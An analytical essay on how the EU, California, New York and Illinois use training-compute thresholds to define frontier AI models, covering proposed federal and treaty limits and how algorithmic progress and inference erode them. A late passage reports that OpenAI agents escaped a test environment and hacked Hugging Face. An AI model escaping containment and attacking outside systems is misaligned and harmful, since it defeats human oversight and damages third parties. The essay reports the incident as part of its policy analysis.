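Article 51 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for the "cumulative" computation used for training. An explanatory recital at the front of the Act defines this total as all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from.

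A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The technical documentation it keeps for the Commission must include the training compute.

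Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" the Act is aimed at, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. START I, by contrast, did not allow a party to argue that an individual missile carried fewer warheads than the number attributed to it.

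### California's definition, and two states that copied it

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law, however dangerous it is. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because its findings say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation.

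Both laws count every operation equally, so a developer doesn't get a lower count by training with shorter numbers. The American chip rules, by contrast, give less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in using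 their models internally.

The wording has a gap where two companies build one model. Suppose one company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and publishes it, and a second spends 2 × 10²⁵ on improving it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result looks like a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. On a literal reading, nobody owes the state a report. (The EU has a separate rule for modified models, based on a third of the original's compute.)

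The phrase "intends to use" also determines when the duties begin. If a developer plans to exceed 10²⁶ operations, the law covers it as soon as it starts training. If it decides only later to exceed that number by adding more reinforcement learning, the law covers it from that decision.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition. The version New York's governor signed in December 2025 also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Removing the distillation clause weakens the law, because a distilled model can gain much of a larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute.

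Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The differences among the three states are mostly in what follows from crossing the line:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
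| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with risk frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) words a registration requirement as a ban: no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are for failures such as not reporting an incident.

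None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its operation count or gives a method for calculating it. Each company decides whether it has crossed the threshold. New York's regulator could ask for the number by adding it to the disclosure form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to whatever they reasonably need, but only companies that already count themselves as large frontier developers will hire an auditor. California is still working out how to apply its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state has to make.

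This light touch is deliberate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how stricter state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the companies already did became law. John Bailey defends the result in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that disclosure is the right place to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

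### How to estimate training compute

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For pretraining, developers usually rely on the rule of thumb from the first section:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

The 6 comes from adding up the operations per parameter in the two parts of a training step. To predict a token, the computer multiplies a signal by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change. This takes about four more, because the computer has to work out the effects of both the parameters and the signals that passed through them.

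Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so N has to be the number of *active* parameters. Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model is over the EU's threshold and under California's. If it has two trillion parameters in total, mistakenly using that figure would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well over both thresholds.

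Now suppose the developer spends another 3 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning:

7.2 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The model is now over California's threshold as well, but by only 2 percent, and the choice of estimation method can easily change the total by more than that. For example, engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recomputing them when needed. If they do this for the whole model, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A pretraining run that comes to 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula then comes to about 1.07 × 10²⁶ if every operation the chips performed is counted. The state laws do not specify which count to use.

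An outsider who doesn't know N or D can start from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs often get around 40 percent of that. With 20,000 such chips, the pretraining in the example would take

(7.2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 104 days.

An inspector who knew how many chips a company had and how long they had run could check whether the company's declared total was plausible. The check would not reveal whether the chips had trained one model or several.

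### Why lawmakers chose operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the most careful case for using training compute as the unit. It argues that training compute can be known early, because a developer has to plan the size of a run before paying for it. Outsiders can verify it, at least in principle, and it correlates with what models can do and therefore with the harm they might cause. The paper argues that no other available measure combines these features.

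A test of ability has to wait until there is a model to test. Spending can be known in advance, but how much compute it buys depends on the price of chips. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, which is over the $100 million floor in the first version of New York's law. At $1 an hour the same training costs about $69 million, so that version would not have covered an equally capable model.

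Heim and Koessler, however, called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and described a compute threshold as an initial filter that picks out models worth examining. They wrote that regulators should use the threshold to require notifications, evaluations and risk assessments, and that the findings, not compute alone, should determine what safeguards a developer has to adopt.

The EU's law follows this advice fairly closely, since a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in that group. California's law also comes close, because the safeguards it requires are mostly those in the company's own framework. By the standards of the first section, compute is a good measure for the other side to check, but it tracks the limit's purpose less well.

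The specific figure of 10²⁶ has much weaker support. The Biden administration first used it in an executive order in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the current definitions. It cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, whereas lawmakers had wanted to single out a handful. A threshold that covers 200 models is still workable if the duties are light, and California's revenue test will exempt many smaller developers from the heavier duties. But the number of covered models is a poor guide to how many of them are dangerous.

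From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets all three criteria better than tests of ability do. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

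### The fight over a federal line

The United States has no federal law of this kind. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵.

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ training operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government could block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic also expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities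 may eventually make more sense.

In October a draft bill based on these ideas leaked to the press, and the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

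Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks pointed out that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. He argued that rules written for those models would burden small developers, while the richest laboratories could absorb the cost most easily.

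Sacks is right about the distance, but his objection has much less force if the law keeps Anthropic's second test. A startup that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $50 million a year and spends $200 million on research would be over the compute line but still exempt. A successful startup may eventually outgrow the exemption, but a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford to file reports. Still, choosing 10²⁵ over 10²⁶ would make little difference to Anthropic, whose leading models would presumably be over either line, so the extra duties would fall on its smaller rivals.

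The two sides also disagree about the purpose of the threshold. If the law is meant for whoever is at the frontier, the threshold should rise as the frontier moves, and on Sacks's figure California's is already ten times too low. If it is meant for models that could help kill many people, the threshold should depend on how much compute it takes to build one, which falls as methods improve. The existing laws mix the two purposes. California defines catastrophic risk by a fixed number of casualties or dollars, but the yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of "frontier model" up to date with the frontier. A fixed danger seems to me the better basis for a safety law, although it is harder to turn into a number.

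Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some critics thought the bill too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a dangerous model. He wanted the government to be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. His objection would apply wherever Congress set the compute threshold.

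### A line that forbids training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have to report each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to an international technical body before it began, including the training code and an estimate of the operations, and the body could refuse permission or monitor the run. Runs below 10²² would be exempt from these requirements.

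| Line | Operations | The example model, at 1.02 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 10,200 times the line |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | 102 times the line |
| EU law and Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ | 10.2 times the line |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 1.02 times the line |

The ban's threshold is so low because the ban is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence while letting people keep using today's safe applications. By Sacks's figure for leading models, the threshold is a thousand times below the frontier. That gap leaves room for error, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. A separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training restricts how much anyone could improve existing large models.

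The institute proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the agreement can't rely on companies to classify themselves. The parties would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a laboratory with a small hidden cluster could not go far above the ban's threshold in any useful time. It could reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, so some reportable runs would probably escape notice.

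Under a law like California's, a developer wrongly placed above the threshold writes some extra reports, and one wrongly placed below it avoids them. Under a ban, the same errors would stop a project that should have been allowed, or could allow one that the treaty was meant to prevent. Developers would also have far more reason to dispute the count, split a run into parts or leave out some of the work. Regulators can tolerate some ambiguity in a disclosure law, such as whether to count six or eight operations per parameter, but a ban would need an agreed answer.

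A ban also relies on compute more than Heim and Koessler thought justified, because the amount of compute alone determines what a developer may do. The institute would presumably reply that testing a superintelligent model after building it comes too late. If so, a crude threshold set very low is better than an accurate test that comes too late, but it would also stop a great many harmless models, including most of the ones that companies now sell.

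The institute judged that its agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. But it acknowledged that better training methods could make the agreement less effective, so the draft would prohibit some AI research as well as large training runs.

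## How far do better algorithms weaken a compute limit?

A compute threshold loses force as developers learn to get more capability out of each operation. Researchers express this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

effective compute = C × gᵗ

Here C is the number of training operations, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since the base year. If g is 3, developers need a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. What took 10²⁶ operations in the base year then takes 10²⁵ after

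log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

By then, a developer could stay at the European Union's threshold and match a model that once needed enough compute to reach California's threshold. The answer depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g range from about 2 to 60.

| Yearly gain, g | Time until 10²⁵ operations do the work of 10²⁶ | Effective compute of a 10²⁶ run after three years |
|---|---|---|
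| 2.1 | 3.1 years | 9.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 1 year | 10²⁹ |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.2 × 10³¹ |

A fixed limit would still slow developers down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If algorithms also improved threefold a year (g = 3), effective compute would have grown by a factor of about 12 a year (4.1 × 3). A developer held at a fixed cap would get only the threefold gain from algorithms.

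### How researchers estimate the gain

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers infer it by comparing models that got similar results from different amounts of compute. For some time the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. But developers were adopting better algorithms and building larger models at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this might cut the total estimated gain by a factor of ten.

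Newer estimates use benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that capability plotted against the logarithm of training compute forms a straight line. Better algorithms move the line up, and the size of the shift is used to calculate how much compute they save. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times each year, "possibly even ten times or more". That figure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

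The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ ban. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and, for each score, tracks the models that set a new low in the compute used to reach it. A weighted average across the scores gives a 60-fold gain per year, but the weights are subjective. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the author preferred the median because a few unusual models pull the average up. Three score levels without those models still show 16- to 26-fold gains per year. Many closed models are missing because outsiders don't have good compute figures for them.

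A 60-fold gain each year is hard to believe as a lasting rate, because after three years 16 H100 chips could do the work of a 10²⁶ run in less than a day. Part of the gain may come from small models that learned from the output of larger ones, whose compute is not counted in the small model's total. But for a regulator worried about how soon a second developer can copy a dangerous ability, it makes little difference whether the saving came from a better algorithm or from someone else's model.

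Some estimates of algorithmic progress look similar but measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving time for training compute alongside a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a figure of 3 times a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure measures progress in the computation needed to run models, so it can't confirm a rate for training. *The Price of Progress* derives it from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The same caution applies to the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given test score in Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*.

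A regulator could defend any value from about 2 to 10 for g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. A compute threshold would therefore weaken by a factor of ten in about one to three years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tested for a difference and judged it negligible, but Gundlach and colleagues found a large one.

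They started with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, and removed later improvements to see how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they could not test, the total stayed under 100. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

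Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and multiplied the gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
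| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 |
| Total, after rounding | about 3,360 |

That works out at about 2.1 times a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, the total gain may be only about 20.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating a trend across several powers of ten, and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, the basic finding affects how to write the formula for g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual formula as misspecified and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them.

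Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organization Forethought, thinks the correction is modest for recent progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the apparent gain is

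10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

But some of that gain may exist only because the new model is larger. The company could instead train a model with the 2026 methods and the old budget of 10²⁵. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. Davidson expects the two answers to be close for real companies, because they probably compare models made only months apart.

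The lower figure is the relevant one for a compute limit, because a developer at the cap cannot move to a larger scale. A cap may also slow the discovery of new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restrictions on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

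The dependence of algorithmic gains on scale would give a low threshold some protection, but mainly against methods that nobody has discovered yet. Gundlach and colleagues found small gains at 10¹⁶ operations and very large ones at about 10²², where monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty's ban starts a hundred times higher. A laboratory that stayed just under the ban would therefore keep nearly all the advantage of the Transformer, along with whatever else developers have already learned from larger runs.

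### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability, and some took considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported that he later clarified that the statement also covered post-training.

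A model can be among the best in the world and still fall outside the definition of a "frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois. A company with one model over the compute threshold remains a frontier developer under California's law, but it doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report for a model below the threshold.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and nobody can work out g without at least two totals and a comparison of what the models could do. "Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶, and he lowered that guess after the disclosure. If people who follow the subject closely can be this far off, a treaty partner relying on outside estimates could be too.

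McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and McCandlish said the rules missed this incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ compute line. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold may be the harm an incident must cause before a company has to report it, in which case a lower compute line would not have made the incident reportable.

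The disclosure weakens the suspicion that Anthropic's proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ would add duties only for its rivals. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, and perhaps to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. He acknowledged that he can't see other developers' figures.

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion for international limits. A proposal called Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN warned that if frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods cut that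 to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, or about a month on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed. Both of Nesov's inputs are guesses, but a project of that size would be hard to hide.

### Could the threshold keep up?

**A falling schedule.** Legislators or treaty negotiators could write a falling threshold into the rule. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ in 2027 and fell by a factor of three each year would reach 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2030. Everyone would know the numbers in advance, and no agency would have to set them. But the drafters would have to guess g. If the true figure were 10, a model just under the 2030 threshold could have 37 times the effective compute they had meant to allow. If it were 2.1, the threshold would apply to models with only a third of the intended amount.

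The schedule would also cover increasingly small developers. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations costs about $5 million, which a startup or a well-funded university laboratory can afford. Smaller runs are also harder to detect, so a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover runs that inspectors can't find. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000.

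A technical body could instead measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency each year and lower the threshold by that amount. California has twice considered giving officials the power to update its definitions. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency revise the definition of a covered model every year. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer so that the law would keep up with technology. Legislators removed that power to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so.

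SB 1047 indexed a dollar amount to inflation. Governments have an agreed statistic for inflation but none for algorithmic efficiency. The choice of baseline alone can determine the measured gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. These models gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

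A treaty would therefore have to name the reference algorithm, the test and the scale. Each year, inspectors could train a reference model with the best methods available and record how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score. At the same chip price, a test at 10²² operations costs about $14,000 and one at 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. The cheaper test would miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Either test would miss methods that companies keep secret, and companies would have a reason to hide them, because a smaller measured gain would leave the threshold higher. Davidson wants companies to publish their own comparisons, but inspectors would need access to the underlying training records before a limit could depend on those numbers.

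The threshold could also be updated each year and set at, for example, a tenth of the compute used in the previous year's largest training run. This would cover only a small group of developers, and the body in charge would need only a declared total from each. But companies have kept those totals secret for competitive reasons, and Ansari notes that the existing rules rely on developers' own figures.

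Such a threshold also moves in the wrong direction for a law aimed at a fixed danger. If the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶, although the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability has fallen. One company could raise the threshold for everybody by training one very large model, and the most efficient developer might never reach it. On McCandlish's account, a threshold of 10²⁶ would already not cover most of this year's Claude models.

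**Limits on research.** MIRI's draft would try to keep g itself low by prohibiting research that makes training more efficient. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and monitors would check the code against a list of those algorithms.

Of the four repairs, this one would apply to the most people, including university researchers and anyone with a good idea and a small computer. Monitors would see only the runs that someone declared or that they found themselves. A researcher could still work out a new method on paper and test it using fewer than 10²² operations. The evidence on scale supports MIRI's proposal here, because small experiments may not reveal which ideas would matter in a large run. But MIRI warns that verification would become harder if AI systems that can do AI research spread widely. MIRI acknowledges that its proposal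 is a gamble. It assumes that 10²⁴ operations with the old algorithms, and 10²² with whatever illicit research produces, are both too little to build a superintelligence.

### A first filter that someone revises

An outdated threshold can still serve for a while as the first filter that Heim and Koessler described, but how long depends on how often it is revised. If a legislature updates the number every two years, the threshold drifts between updates by a factor of 4.4 when g is 2.1, by 9 when g is 3 and by 100 when g is 10. Annual updates would keep the drift to a factor of 10 or less in all three cases. Regulators can reduce the damage further if they have the power to designate a capable model below the threshold, as the European Commission does. McCandlish similarly argued that rules should also consider what models can do and how much they accelerate research. California's advisers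 went further in November 2026, recommending baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ rather than lowering it, because more and more models exceed 10²⁵. That would keep the workload manageable, but it would also exempt models that match or surpass the ones the threshold originally covered.

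A ban on large training runs has no later stage to correct errors in what the compute limit covers, so the limit needs a margin. By Sacks's figure for leading models, the limit in MIRI's ban has a thousandfold margin. Algorithmic progress would use up that margin in 6.3 years at a threefold gain per year, or in three years at a tenfold gain.

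## What does training compute miss about reinforcement learning and inference?

Better algorithms increase the capability gained from each training operation. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, and a training compute threshold counts only part of that work. The model becomes more capable while the counted compute barely changes, which is the closest AI parallel to putting more warheads on a missile in the same silo.

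### How a finished model gains ability

The EU and the three American states count the operations used for reinforcement learning, but a small number of those operations can greatly improve a model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The extra training that produced o1 probably added less than 20 percent to the compute used for GPT-4o.

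Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 20 percent for reinforcement learning. The total of 9.6 × 10²⁵ falls below California's threshold, but on those questions the model could match one pretrained with about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

This gap narrows as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives an example in which reinforcement learning grows tenfold, from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent. The counted total rises by only about 9 percent. Once the two stages are equal in size, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by

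(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5.

A chart xAI showed at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point. Thresholds therefore missed most of the early gains from reinforcement learning but would register a much larger reinforcement learning effort. A newer model can still have a lower count than an older one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

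The remaining gains come when someone uses the model, so no training total includes them. One source of these gains is longer reasoning. Ord compared two Claude models, the later of which was probably the earlier one with reasoning training added. At the same answer length, the later model did only a little better. Most of its improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long. Epoch AI compared the same pair and credited training and longer reasoning about equally. They may disagree partly over what counts as training, since the later model wrote two to three times as much even with extended reasoning switched off.

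A user can also run a model many times on one problem and keep the best result. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this parallel scaling, as opposed to the sequential kind, in which a single line of reasoning gets longer. If a model solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

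1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

The user still has to recognize the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a test and hard when it is an essay.

Software around the model can let it search the web, run code and keep notes between steps. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the system's ability then lies as much in this "scaffolding" as in the model. Several copies of the model can also divide up a job. Wilson Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how the coding company Cursor had a team of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

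### How much training can inference replace?

The early estimates of how inference compute compares with training compute predate reasoning models. Ord cites work by Andy Jones (2021), who studied board games, and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023). In both studies, using 1,000 times as much inference compute was worth roughly as much as using 100 times as much training compute.

On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord found a similar rate of improvement for a Claude model on another version of AIME, and for many OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's AIME score only from about 33 to 66 percent, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much.

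Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about the 10,000 figure because it depends on slopes read off a few points in OpenAI's charts. Better methods have probably improved the return on reinforcement learning since then. But Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often more efficient for problems a model can already sometimes solve.

The gains differ greatly from one task to another:

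| Task | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | o1 with 100 times the inference | Score rises from about 20 to 80 percent |
| PhD-level science questions | o1 against GPT-4o | Worth about 9 times the pretraining compute |
| Working out where a photo was taken | Reasoning models against earlier ones | Almost no gain |
| Creative writing | Reasoning models against earlier ones | Almost no gain |
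| Translation | Reasoning on against reasoning off | Slightly worse |

In *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), extra reasoning lowered models' scores on a standard measure of translation quality by slightly more than one point across about 18,100 sentence pairs. Epoch AI found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of all the tests it tracks. It warns that the share of real work that gains nothing may be higher, because such tests tend to use problems with clear right answers, where reasoning helps most.

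*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a small model can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems if it uses inference well, though this depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a mathematical model of repeated sampling and finds that sampling more answers beats more training only when the method of choosing among them is reliable and the task is easy enough.

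The gains from more inference can also flatten out. If a model has no chance of solving a problem on any attempt, a thousand attempts won't help. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that most abilities level off after that. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue further, with 100,000 to a million times the inference compute reducing training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These estimates rest largely on the 2023 work, and the plateaus have probably moved since. OpenAI's o3 already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

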